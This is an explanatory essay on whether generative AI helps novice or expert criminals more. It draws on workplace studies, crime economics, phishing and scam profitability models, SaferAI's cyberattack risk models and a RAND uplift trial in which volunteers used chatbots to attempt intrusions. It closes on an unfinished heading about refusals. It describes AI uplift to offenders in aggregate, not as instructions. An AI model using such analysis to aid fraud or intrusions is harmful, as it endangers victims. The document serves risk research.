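# Does generative AI help unskilled or expert bad actors more?

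## What workplace studies found, and how to ask the same about crime

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound on request. Most people who use it do so for ordinary purposes such as office work, programming and study. Some use it for hacking, for fraud, or to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and many researchers and officials worry that it could help someone build a biological weapon. In each of these areas, AI might mainly turn people with no criminal skill into passable offenders, or it might mainly make skilled offenders faster and more dangerous. The difference matters because many new, mediocre offenders are a problem for banks, police and ordinary internet users, while a few much stronger ones are a problem for hospitals, governments and other targets that could previously keep most attackers out.

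For several years, economists have studied whether generative AI helps beginners or experts more in ordinary jobs, where they can use employers' records and recruit volunteers. They most often find that beginners gain the most. Whether this is also true of crime depends on why beginners gain more in those jobs and on what counts as a gain.

Here, a novice is someone without training in the task, and an expert is someone who could already do it well without AI. Uplift is how much better a person does with AI than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Someone who could have found the same instructions online in ten minutes therefore gets little uplift from a chatbot. Skill-levelling means weaker performers gain more than stronger ones, so the gap between them narrows.

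### Evidence that weaker workers gain most

The best-known case of skill-levelling comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells business software. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions by text chat from small business owners in the United States. Sessions averaged about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during the chat and linked to internal technical documents. Workers could send, change or ignore the suggestions.

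The company trained workers in small online sessions run by two trainers, and a fixed budget capped the number of users, so people in the same team and office got the assistant at different times, mostly between the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. This let the economists compare each worker's record before and after getting the assistant with the records of colleagues who were still waiting. Managers chose the order, so this was not a randomised trial, but a pilot that gave the assistant to a random half of about 50 workers produced similar results.

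On average, workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The economists ranked workers on an index of speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction, and divided them into fifths. The bottom fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change. The top fifth handled slightly more chats per hour, but solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems and left customers a little less satisfied. Less experienced workers also gained more. Workers with two months in the job and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months and no assistant.

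The proposed explanation is that the tool passed on the habits of top performers to weaker workers. The supplier took GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on past support conversations and their outcomes, giving extra weight to top performers' conversations. The tool's suggestions therefore contained habits that good workers may never have put into words, such as when to ask one more question before proposing a fix. These habits were new to weak workers, while top workers mostly received suggestions to do what they already did, which gave them more to read.

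Several details fit this account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that weaker workers changed how they wrote in chats more than strong ones did, and that the two groups' wording grew more alike. Workers who followed the suggestions most closely gained about 25%, against 10% for those who followed them least. During software outages, people who had used it for a few months still worked faster than they had before getting it, which suggests that they had learned something. The biggest time savings came on moderately rare problems, where the model had enough past conversations to draw on and an individual worker did not. The assistant made no suggestions on topics with too little data.

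This was one tool in one firm with a fairly stable product, and the economists warn against generalising from it. The tool also used GPT-3, a very early model released more than two years before ChatGPT. But later experiments with newer models have often also found that weaker workers gain more. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in early 2024, with 5,940 customer-service workers who had less than a year in the job. The AI assistant cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 8.2% and raised customer ratings slightly. The weakest workers gained most, while the top fifth received lower ratings and had more customers come back about the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way these top workers handled several chats at once. Over-reliance is probably not the reason, since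 the top workers used the assistant less than others did.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test in Argentina. The researchers asked 1,174 adults to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution, and randomly chose who could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Without it, people with more education outscored people with less by 0.548 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). With it, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large. Both groups improved a great deal, the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.834. In a follow-up exercise without the assistant, a gap of 0.200 reappeared between the more and less educated people who had used it.

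Cruces and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments with similar results. Among 758 management consultants working on tasks that the model could handle, AI improved the performance of the initially weaker half by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. In field experiments with 4,867 software developers, an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more for less experienced developers.

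These results are hard to apply directly to crime, because even the bottom fifth of a company's workers have been selected and trained. They are beginners compared with their colleagues, but hardly novices in the sense defined above. The Argentine experiment comes closer because it recruited from the general public, but its task was self-contained and needed no specialist knowledge, unlike breaking into a company's network.

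### Evidence that stronger workers gain most

The clearest exception is *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, in which Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small business owners a business adviser based on GPT-4. On average, it had no significant effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they acted on.

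According to an account from Columbia Business School, where co-author David Holtz works, the trial had 640 participants, who ran farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés. Half could consult the assistant over WhatsApp and the other half received written business-training guides, so the trial measured the assistant's uplift over an ordinary alternative. Struggling owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which cost them money and didn't fix the underlying problem. Successful owners picked out the suggestions that suited their circumstances. Holtz said, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access."

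The findings on programming are more confusing. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) used a program trained to recognise AI-written code to analyse more than 30 million contributions to public software projects by about 160,000 developers. It estimates that by the end of 2024 AI was writing about 29% of new functions (small self-contained blocks of code) in the United States. Moving from no AI use to that level was associated with a 3.6% rise in a developer's output. Senior developers accounted for all of the rise, with a gain of 6.2%. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, even though they used AI more. AI wrote 37% of the code from newcomers to the platform, compared with 27% from the most experienced developers. Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

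This contradicts the field experiments with developers, and it is hard to say which to believe. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, because Daniotti et al. observed people who chose for themselves when to use AI. They also counted contributions without judging their quality. But they captured years of real use, in projects where beginners may not be given well-defined tasks.

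A third, often-quoted result about programmers is now out of date. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a follow-up, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had been in the original trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for that reason, so the data leave out the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

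The 2025 slowdown was found only among experienced people using the tools of early 2025. Neither trial included beginners for comparison, so the slowdown isn't evidence of skill-levelling. If anything, the follow-up is a reason not to assume that experts have little to gain, since a tool that doesn't help the best workers one year may help them a good deal the next.

### What a beginner needs, and what an offender has

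Beginners seem to gain most when the AI has a good answer, when they can recognise it as good, and when an employer handles the rest of the job. The support workers had all three. Their assistant drew on thousands of solved cases and made no suggestion where it had too few, and they could see the customer's reaction within minutes. The Kenyan shopkeepers also had a capable model, but they had nobody to tell them which of its ideas to ignore, and a bad decision might take weeks to affect their revenue.

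*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly concludes that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, while the findings on complex tasks are mixed. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers an explanation. When the task is to produce something, such as a draft, the model's output is about equally good whoever asks for it, so the weakest users have the most to gain. On analytical tasks, AI may instead amplify the skill a person already has, which can widen the gap between weaker and stronger users.

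How much of this does an offender have? It varies with the crime.

Whether a model gives a good answer depends partly on the request. Any modern model can write the fluent, polite letter a fraudster needs, because that is ordinary writing. Someone who needs a technique that few people have written down may get a wrong answer, stated confidently. Developers also train their models to decline dangerous requests, which is known as refusal, so a user may not get a good answer even when the model could produce one.

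Recognising a good answer is easy in some crimes and very hard in others. Anyone can judge whether a fake photograph is convincing. A hacker usually finds out fairly soon whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, though perhaps not why it failed. An experiment in a biology laboratory can fail after days of work for many different reasons, and a novice may not notice that it has failed.

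Most lone offenders lack an employer. The support worker had customers who arrived on their own, a stable product, a manager, a wage and no reason to fear arrest. An offender has to find victims, obtain tools and accounts, turn the proceeds into money that is safe to spend, and stay out of prison. Any of these may be the bottleneck, in which case a better letter or better code adds little. In this respect, someone starting out alone in crime seems more like the Kenyan shopkeeper than the support worker. An organised gang, however, may provide a recruit with victims, scripts and bank accounts, so AI would probably help that recruit in much the way it helped new staff in the call centre.

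Most of the evidence so far concerns chatbots and similar assistants, which produce text and leave the user to act on it. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps itself, for instance by running commands and reacting to the results. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that the productivity studies it reviews all tested the older assistants rather than agents. This gap is serious here because an agent that tries something, reads the error message and tries again does some of the checking that a novice cannot do, and some of the work that an employer would otherwise organise.

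The early experiments with agents are small and largely inconclusive. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a website, some with a coding agent and some with a chatbot. The agent helped students finish the first version, but those who used it understood their code less well, and it had not prepared them to extend that code on their own. An offender relying on an agent could similarly get a long way while it worked, then be stuck once it failed or refused. Experienced people do not automatically benefit either. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports that in an industrial test, an agent did not help robotics developers complete more tasks or work faster, largely because they were not used to working with one. According to the paper, this should change with practice.

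### Four ways to become more productive at crime

"Productivity" in the workplace studies usually means output per hour. For crime that is too narrow. AI could raise the harm that offenders do in at least four ways:

- Entry: people take up a kind of crime that they would not otherwise have attempted.
- Success rate: a larger share of attempts succeed.
- Output per person: each offender makes more attempts in the same time.
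- Ceiling: the most harmful or difficult thing that an offender is able to do rises.

A rough formula connects them:

total harm = offenders × attempts per offender × success rate × average harm per success

Entry increases the number of offenders, and a higher ceiling can increase the harm per success. Because the terms multiply, modest increases in more than one of them can produce a large increase in total harm. If AI led to 50% more offenders and made each attempt 50% more likely to succeed, total harm would rise by 125%, other things being equal.

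Workplace studies offer much more evidence on some of these than on others. The 15% gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among support workers was almost entirely in output per person. The share of problems the workers solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, from 82%, an increase the study could not distinguish from zero. At Alibaba, too, the assistant made chats quicker and customers happier but did not change, on average, how many customers came back with the same problem. The call-centre result supports expecting fraudsters to work faster, which is a different threat from convincing more of the people they write to.

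Studies of people who already have a job can't show whether AI draws new people into that work. The nearest legal equivalent to taking up crime is starting a business. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) used registration records for more than 12.8 million new firms in China and found a substantial rise in new firms after the launch of ChatGPT, concentrated in places with more AI-related skill. Small and first-time entrepreneurs accounted for the whole increase. Crime might respond in the same way, although would-be offenders also weigh the risk of punishment and what they could earn legally.

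These studies offer only hints about the ceiling. Daniotti et al. found that senior developers who used AI moved more readily into unfamiliar kinds of software, while early-career developers did not. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) describes a similar split among new ventures. AI makes it easier for founders to start alone, but teams still lead among the best products. If crime followed this pattern, AI would help novices more with entry and experts more with raising the ceiling.

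Even with a single measure, the answer can depend on how the gain is calculated. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success at some crime from 2% to 6%, and an expert's from 60% to 80%. The numbers are invented but not unrealistic for a task that is hard for beginners.

| How to measure the gain | Novice (2% to 6%) | Expert (60% to 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to the starting rate | 3 times as high | 1.33 times as high |
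| In percentage points | 4 | 20 |
| In failures avoided | about 4% fewer failures | 50% fewer failures |
| In odds (successes per failure) | 3.1 times as high | 2.7 times as high |

The novice's success rate has tripled and the expert's has risen by a third, so one could fairly conclude that AI helps novices most. One could just as fairly conclude that it helps experts most, because the expert has gained five times as many percentage points. Measured in odds, the two gains are nearly the same size. The call centre results were not ambiguous in this way, because the weakest workers gained more in both absolute and relative terms. The ambiguity matters far more for crime, where a complete novice may start close to zero.

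For anyone trying to prevent harm, percentage points are usually the most useful of these measures because they convert directly into numbers of victims. A hundred attempts by novices now yield 4 more successes than before, and a hundred attempts by experts yield 20 more. Novices therefore add more successful crimes in total only if they make more than five times as many attempts as experts, which they may well do. If 10,000 novices and 100 experts each make one attempt, AI adds 400 successes among the novices and 20 among the experts.

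That still treats every success as equally bad. If an expert's typical success does more than 20 times as much damage as a novice's, the 20 extra expert crimes do more total damage than the 400 extra novice ones. The ratio may be far below 20 for nuisance fraud, but it could be much higher for attacks on hospitals or power grids.

New offenders can shift the balance back again. Suppose the same technology also leads another 5,000 novices to try. At a 6% success rate they add 300 successful crimes, but comparing success rates before and after would not count any of them. Researchers who assign the task to volunteers cannot count these crimes either, because every volunteer has already agreed to try.

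## An economic model of who turns to crime and what AI changes

To predict how many people AI might draw into crime, we need some account of why people commit it. Economists usually start from *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay by the University of Chicago economist Gary Becker that first appeared in 1968. It argues that people weigh crime against other uses of their time and offend if they expect to get more out of it. On this view, offenders want much the same things as everyone else but face different benefits and costs, so Becker needs no special theory of the criminal personality.

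Becker writes the value of an offence as:

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is the satisfaction a person gets from a given income. A higher p or f makes offending less attractive. So does better-paid legal work, because it raises the value of the alternative.

The formula also covers people who like risk. If the chance of conviction doubles and the sentence halves, the average punishment stays the same, so offenders who care only about the average should commit as many crimes as before. If they commit fewer, they must have preferred a small chance of a heavy sentence, which means they like risk. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that usually found this pattern. People who like risk will accept lower average pay to take it, so some of them will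 turn to crime even when legal work would pay more on average.

For someone who does care only about averages, the condition for taking up a money-making crime is roughly:

attempts × success rate × money kept per success − running costs − expected punishment > legal earnings + cost of learning

All of these are amounts per month, with the cost of learning spread over the time the person expects to spend offending. The left-hand side is the expected payoff, which is an offender's average gain after costs and the risk of punishment. Offenders often keep less than their victims lose, because banks reverse some payments and accomplices take a share.

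AI could change nearly every term, though not in the same way for everyone:

| Term | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | More messages in the same hours | More targets without hiring staff |
| Success rate | Fewer beginner's mistakes | Little change on familiar targets, perhaps more on hard ones |
| Money kept per success | Little change without a way to collect it | More, if richer targets come within reach |
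| Running costs | A small extra cost | Lower, if AI replaces paid helpers |
| Expected punishment | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Cost of learning | Much lower | Already paid |
| Legal earnings | Could go either way | Could go either way |

Only people who have not yet started need to learn, so making crime easier to learn draws in new offenders but does nothing for established ones. AI can also affect legal earnings. The kind of tool that improves a beginner's scam emails also helped beginners in the call centre do their jobs better. AI makes crime less tempting if employers pay more for that improvement, and more tempting if they respond by hiring fewer beginners.

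### What the model implies for one fraud

The following numbers are invented. They describe a simple online fraud, before running costs and punishment.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches a month | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of people who pay | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Money kept per victim | $400 | $1,000 |
| Monthly income without AI | $400 | $40,000 |
| What AI changes | Success rate triples | Approaches double |
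| Monthly income with AI | $1,200 | $80,000 |
| Gain | $800 | $40,000 |

The novice gains more in relative terms and the expert more in absolute terms, as with the success rates in the previous section. Each expert's gain equals that of 50 novices combined, so novices add more stolen money in total only if they outnumber experts by more than 50 to 1.

The threshold is lower if we count victims instead of money. AI brings each novice two more victims a month and each expert 40 more, so novices as a group add more victims once they outnumber experts by more than 20 to one. With 30 novices per expert, novices would account for most of the extra victims, but experts would gain most of the extra money. A police force that counts reports and a bank that counts losses could then reach opposite conclusions about which group had benefited more, each correct by its own measure.

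So far the example covers only people who were already offending. Someone who could earn $1,000 a month legally would make only $400 from this fraud without AI, so it isn't worth starting. With AI, they would make $1,200, so the fraud is worthwhile if its other costs are below $200 a month. The expert's much larger gain doesn't affect entry, because the expert was already offending.

One newcomer doesn't change anyone else's success rate, but ten thousand might lower it. If crowding halves success rates, the novice with AI earns $600 and would do better in the legal job, though a novice whose best legal option pays $500 would still find the fraud worthwhile. The expert's earnings fall back to $40,000, the same as before AI, but the expert now sends twice as many messages.

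Well-informed newcomers would stop arriving long before success rates halved. A fall of one-sixth would cut the novice's $1,200 to $1,000, while the expert would still make about $67,000. Crowding therefore removes newcomers' reason to join but leaves experts with much of what they gained.

### Crowding in phishing

Phishing means sending messages that appear to come from a bank or another trusted organisation to obtain passwords. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares it to fishing in the open sea, because the money that phishers can steal is a shared pool that shrinks with each theft and refills over time. The pool may shrink by more than the amount stolen, because victims become more careful with the money they have left.

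No phisher can reserve part of this pool. While phishing is rare, more effort increases phishers' total takings, but past some peak, extra effort depletes the pool and the total falls. A single owner would stop at or before the peak, but independent phishers keep joining until the average phisher earns no more than other work would pay.

A made-up formula shows what happens when phishing gets cheaper. Let E be the combined effort of all phishers, and let their total takings be E × (10 − E), which peaks at 25 when E is 5. Each unit of effort earns 10 − E. People join until those earnings equal the cost of a unit of effort, including the pay from legal work they give up.

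| Cost per unit of effort | Effort when entry stops | Total takings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 |

Herley and Florêncio conclude that cutting the cost from 2 to 1 leads to more phishing but less stolen money. Whoever gets a cheaper method first makes a profit for a while, but others copy it, and people with poor legal alternatives push out people with better ones. By this reasoning, a surge in AI-written phishing could mean that phishers are earning less.

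The lower half of the table shows why this may not hold for every fraud. When the cost falls from 8 to 6, total takings rise by half, because high costs had kept effort below the level where takings peak. Herley and Florêncio thought phishing had already passed its peak in 2008, since one survey found that 66% of the population had received phishing emails. A fraud that takes weeks of conversation with each victim costs far more to run and might still be below its peak. AI could also enlarge the pool, if better messages fool people who would have seen through the old ones. So cheaper attempts and more convincing attempts can have opposite effects on total losses.

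Herley and Florêncio's figures suggest that phishing paid badly. They estimated that 0.37% of web users typed a password into a phishing site each year and that half of those accounts were then compromised. With 165 million users in the United States and a median loss of $200, total losses would be $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of one widely quoted estimate. Divided among the 113,000 participants that another study counted in an underground market, that is a few hundred dollars each a year.

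The weak point of this estimate is that it uses the median loss. The average loss in the same survey was $886, which would put the total at about $270 million. Herley and Florêncio reasonably distrusted the average because a few exaggerated claims can inflate it. But a few real, very large thefts would inflate it too, and those are the most likely to be the work of experts. Their figures are decent evidence that the typical phisher earned little, but poor evidence of what the best ones earned.

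People may also keep phishing when it doesn't pay. Some are gambling on a big win, and others have read stories about easy money and assume they must be doing something wrong. Herley and Florêncio suggest that experienced phishers exploit this by selling beginners tools and services for more than the beginners will ever make from them. If so, newcomers' beliefs about AI could affect entry more than its actual capabilities do, and some experts may profit from AI mainly by selling it to novices. A later section covers posts on cybercrime forums, which offer some evidence on whether offenders think their markets are saturated.

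A surge in phishing would do harm even if phishers earned less from it, because unsuccessful novices still send many emails. Herley and Florêncio considered the loss of trust in email and online shopping a bigger problem than the stolen money. In a later lecture, Becker counted the time and equipment that thieves use as a loss to society, since that effort creates nothing.

### Why some scammers put people off

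Writing a message is only the start of many frauds. Some scam emails tell absurd stories about stolen riches in Nigeria, although most people have heard of this scam and the sender could easily name another country. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) argues that an absurd story helps the scammer by discouraging replies from people who would later drop out without paying. Sending the email takes almost no effort, but as StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains, dealing with the people who reply takes a lot of work, and many of them realize it is a scam before they pay.

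Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam* quotes Herley's prediction that a more believable email would attract more replies, and more people who would eventually pay, but make less profit. Suppose, in another invented example, that a believable email brings 1,000 replies and 20 of those people eventually pay $2,000 each, while an absurd one brings 100 replies and 10 payers.

| Cost of handling each reply | Profit from the believable email | Profit from the absurd email |
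|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10,000 | $17,000 |
| $1 | $39,000 | $19,900 |

When handling a reply costs $30, the scammer earns more from the absurd email, which puts people off. If an AI chatbot can handle the conversation for $1, the believable email earns far more, and the number of victims doubles from 10 to 20. The believable email becomes the better choice when the cost falls below about $22 per reply. Cheap conversation therefore removes the reason for screening and exposes people too cautious to answer the absurd email.

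Generative AI could also open up frauds that work on very few people. Herley calculates that making suitable victims ten times rarer can cut the number a scammer finds by a factor of a thousand, because attacking most of those who remain no longer covers the cost of targeting the wrong people. When targeting the wrong person costs almost nothing, more of these victims become worth attacking. A lone novice might benefit more from this than a gang that already employs people to chat, since the novice could previously keep up only a few conversations at once.

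However, Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Crude emails may instead come from inexperienced scammers who can't write better ones. If so, AI's better writing helps them straight away. But if the crudeness is a deliberate filter, a chatbot that only polishes the first email could leave the sender worse off, and profits rise only when AI also takes over the conversation.

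### Bottlenecks

To profit from a victim who agrees to pay, an offender has to receive the money and move it somewhere safe before the bank stops or reverses the transfer. Herley and Florêncio assumed that only half of the people who gave away a password had their accounts compromised, partly because banks would spot some of the attempts.

A bottleneck is a step with a fixed capacity, which is different from a step that often fails. If a bank blocks nine transfers in ten, tripling the number of victims still triples the number of successful thefts. Suppose instead that the novice in the fraud example has accounts that can safely receive only two payments a month. AI raises the number of paying victims from one to three, but the novice can collect from only two and earns $800 instead of $1,200. A newcomer would then earn more from legal work, which pays $1,000. An expert who can collect from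 only 50 victims a month would gain $10,000 from AI instead of $40,000.

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, also have bottlenecks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked cybersecurity experts what keeps people out of this business. Many ransomware attackers are affiliates, who use software and services from a larger criminal group. Some experts thought the hardest part of becoming an affiliate was getting accepted by such a group. LockBit, once the most active group, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work without a group, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement, although victims would have less reason to take an attacker they hadn't heard of seriously.

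AI can help offenders find new ways around some of these limits. But a deposit, a criminal reputation and a supply of usable bank accounts are hard to get from a chatbot, and experts are more likely to have them already. Where a lack of these limits a crime, AI should help experts more than we would expect from looking only at how much it improves novices' technical skills.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

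The most detailed attempt to put numbers on this is the report by Murray and colleagues, which the research organisation SaferAI led. It models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates the yearly damage from each by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker, the probability of success and the harm per success. These are nearly the same four factors as in the previous section's formula for total harm. To get the probability of success, the report multiplies the probabilities of each necessary step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

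The starting estimate, without AI, is that 10 gangs each make 200 ransomware attacks a year on small and medium-sized firms. About 6.4% of the attacks succeed technically, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million in ransom and recovery. Victims' losses therefore total about $102 million a year.

The report also checks whether the business would be worth the gang's while, which is in effect a test of the entry condition. Only about 30% of successful attacks lead to a payment, so a successful attack brings in $165,000 on average, and a gang takes in about $2.1 million a year. After the ransomware group's cut of about 20% and other costs, each of the gang's ten members would earn perhaps $150,000. Murray and colleagues compare this with an assumed salary of $30,000 for a cybersecurity professional in Russia. In Western Europe or the United States, $150,000 would be an unexceptional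 income for such a professional, who would also be giving up a legal career. The calculation leaves out the risk of prison, but it suggests why the same AI tool might draw skilled people into crime in one country and not in another.

The report then estimates what happens when attackers have full access to the best AI of late 2025. It grades attackers on a scale that runs from hobbyists to the best state hacking units:

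| Attacker | Attacks modelled | Change in expected yearly damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 | Phishing followed by invoice fraud | Largest relative rise of the nine |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft and extortion; stealing logins to sell | Rise in both |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overloading online services; ransomware against smaller firms; ransomware against large firms | Rise in the first two, fall for large firms |
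| Leading hacking institutions | Sabotage of a smaller and of a larger power network | Rise in both |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a defence company | Fall |

Apart from the large effect on amateur phishing, Murray and colleagues find no clear relation between an attacker's skill and the benefit from AI. No single one of the four factors explains most of the increase. The number of attacks per attacker was not the largest contributor in any of the nine models, partly because more attacks mean more chances of getting caught. In the call centre, by contrast, output per person accounted for almost the whole gain.

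Comparing small and large targets in the models also tests whether AI raises the ceiling on what attackers can do. In the estimates for ransomware, AI brings in more gangs to attack smaller firms but hardly any to attack large ones. The estimates for power networks are more mixed. As AI improves, the number of attackers going after large networks grows faster than the number going after small ones, but the number of successful attacks grows more slowly for large networks.

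These estimates are too weakly supported to rely on heavily. Human experts produced estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware against smaller firms. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. When estimating the effect of AI, one of them gave a figure three times lower than the starting value, apparently having overlooked that value. For the other eight models, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible numbers. For the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger.

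The ranges are also very wide. With late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' most likely estimate of yearly damage from ransomware against smaller firms was around $100 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The apparent fall in espionage is doubtful too. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the starting estimates, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes.

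Another problem with the result for amateur phishing is that the two tests the researchers used to represent AI's ability, Cybench and BountyBench, consist of technical security tasks and don't measure how well a model can deceive people. The simulated experts had good general reasons to expect AI to help with phishing, such as its ability to write personalised emails, but no measurements to base a number on.

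The human experts' discussion may be more useful than their estimates. Some argued that, on one step of the ransomware attack, a modest AI system would help weaker gangs but do little for strong ones, while a more capable system could help them all. If they are right, skill-levelling could be temporary, with weaker attackers benefiting first and stronger ones later. The estimates are for the AI of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

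SaferAI's own account of the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, acknowledges that nobody has yet checked the models against real incidents. The models also assume that defences stay the same and that the factors are independent of one another. A commenter objected that the number of attacks should rise sharply when an attack becomes very profitable, and that returns should then fall as defenders respond and the easiest targets run out. The nine models include neither this entry condition nor this crowding. SaferAI replied that it could model such links but would need experts to estimate even more numbers. For now, its models list what AI might change, with rough guesses attached, and can't show how many new offenders higher profits would attract or how soon crowding would stop them.

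### Offenders who want something other than money

Many offenders are not trying to maximise their income. Becker's formula covers them because it counts "psychic" income as well as money. Suppose a teenager in the fraud example values the admiration of friends at $700 a month. Adding the $400 from the fraud gives $1,100, which is more than the $1,000 from the legal job, so this teenager would choose fraud even without AI raising the profits.

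An economist can explain almost any crime afterwards by assuming a large enough psychological reward, so the model makes useful predictions only when some of the reward can be measured in advance. It works best for fraud and ransomware, and much less well for people who act on an ideology or a grudge. Someone determined to kill many people does not weigh the plan against the wages they would give up. Lack of ability or fear of getting caught usually holds such a person back, so AI matters mainly if it raises their chance of success or the maximum harm they could do.

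The model also doesn't fit people whom criminals force to send scam messages. They have no real choice of occupation, so what they could earn legally doesn't matter. Their captors make the relevant calculation, and might use AI to get more out of each captive or to do without captives. The model doesn't fit state hackers either, because they usually receive a salary and a government decides how many to employ and what they attack.

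Crowding also depends on the motive. Phishers compete for the same money, so each newcomer makes phishing a little less rewarding for the rest. People who make sexual deepfakes of classmates don't compete with each other, so if AI makes the deepfakes easier to produce, nothing comparable to falling profits will discourage newcomers.

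## A trial of novices and technical users attempting network intrusions

The damage estimates by Murray and colleagues depend largely on opinions about how much AI would help attackers. Researchers can measure part of that help directly by recruiting volunteers, giving a random half of them AI, and asking everyone to break into practice computers. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, ran such a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026.

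Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that made up a complete intrusion. The half with AI used leading chatbots of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Because the trial studied attackers below expert level, it can show whether AI helps novices more than moderately skilled people, but not whether it helps novices more than experts.

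| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge, compared with no AI | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

These results look like skill-levelling, but most of them, including the differences in speed, were not statistically significant and could plausibly be due to chance.

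### What 157 people can show

A non-significant result is not evidence that AI made no difference, especially in a small trial. Suppose the two tiers were the same size. Each of the four groups (novices and technical participants, with and without AI) would then have about 39 people. Suppose also that 20% of novices completed the easiest chain without AI and 38% with it. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result, would be:

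√(0.20 × 0.80 / 39 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 39) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the true effect on novices could be anything from a 2-point fall to a 38-point rise.

Comparing the tiers is even harder, because chance affects both estimates. If technical participants went from 50% to 55%, the novices' gain would be 13 points larger than theirs, with an interval from about −17 to +43. RAND would have needed more than 1,600 volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. The group sizes and starting rates are invented, but no realistic choice would make 157 people enough. The novices' larger gain is only weak evidence on its own, though it is somewhat more believable because it fits what economists found in the call centre.

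Another problem is that the speed figures cover only people who finished. If some weaker novices finished only because they had AI, they were probably slower than average, and the comparison would understate how much AI sped up the rest.

On the harder chains, the difficulty itself could hide what AI did. To complete a chain, a person has to get through every step. If there are ten steps and each has the same chance of success, the chance of completing the chain is that number multiplied by itself ten times:

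| Chance of getting through each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing each step of a ten-step chain from 50% to 70%, and a technical participant's from 70% to 90%. Both gain 20 points per step, but in groups of 39 we would expect about one novice and about 14 technical participants to finish the chain. A researcher who counted only completed chains would conclude that AI did almost nothing for novices. On a harder chain, neither group's improvement would show up. We therefore can't tell from RAND's harder chains which group AI helped more, though the results do show that neither group could complete a difficult intrusion in the time available with the chatbots of 2025.

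### Help with starting, and refusals

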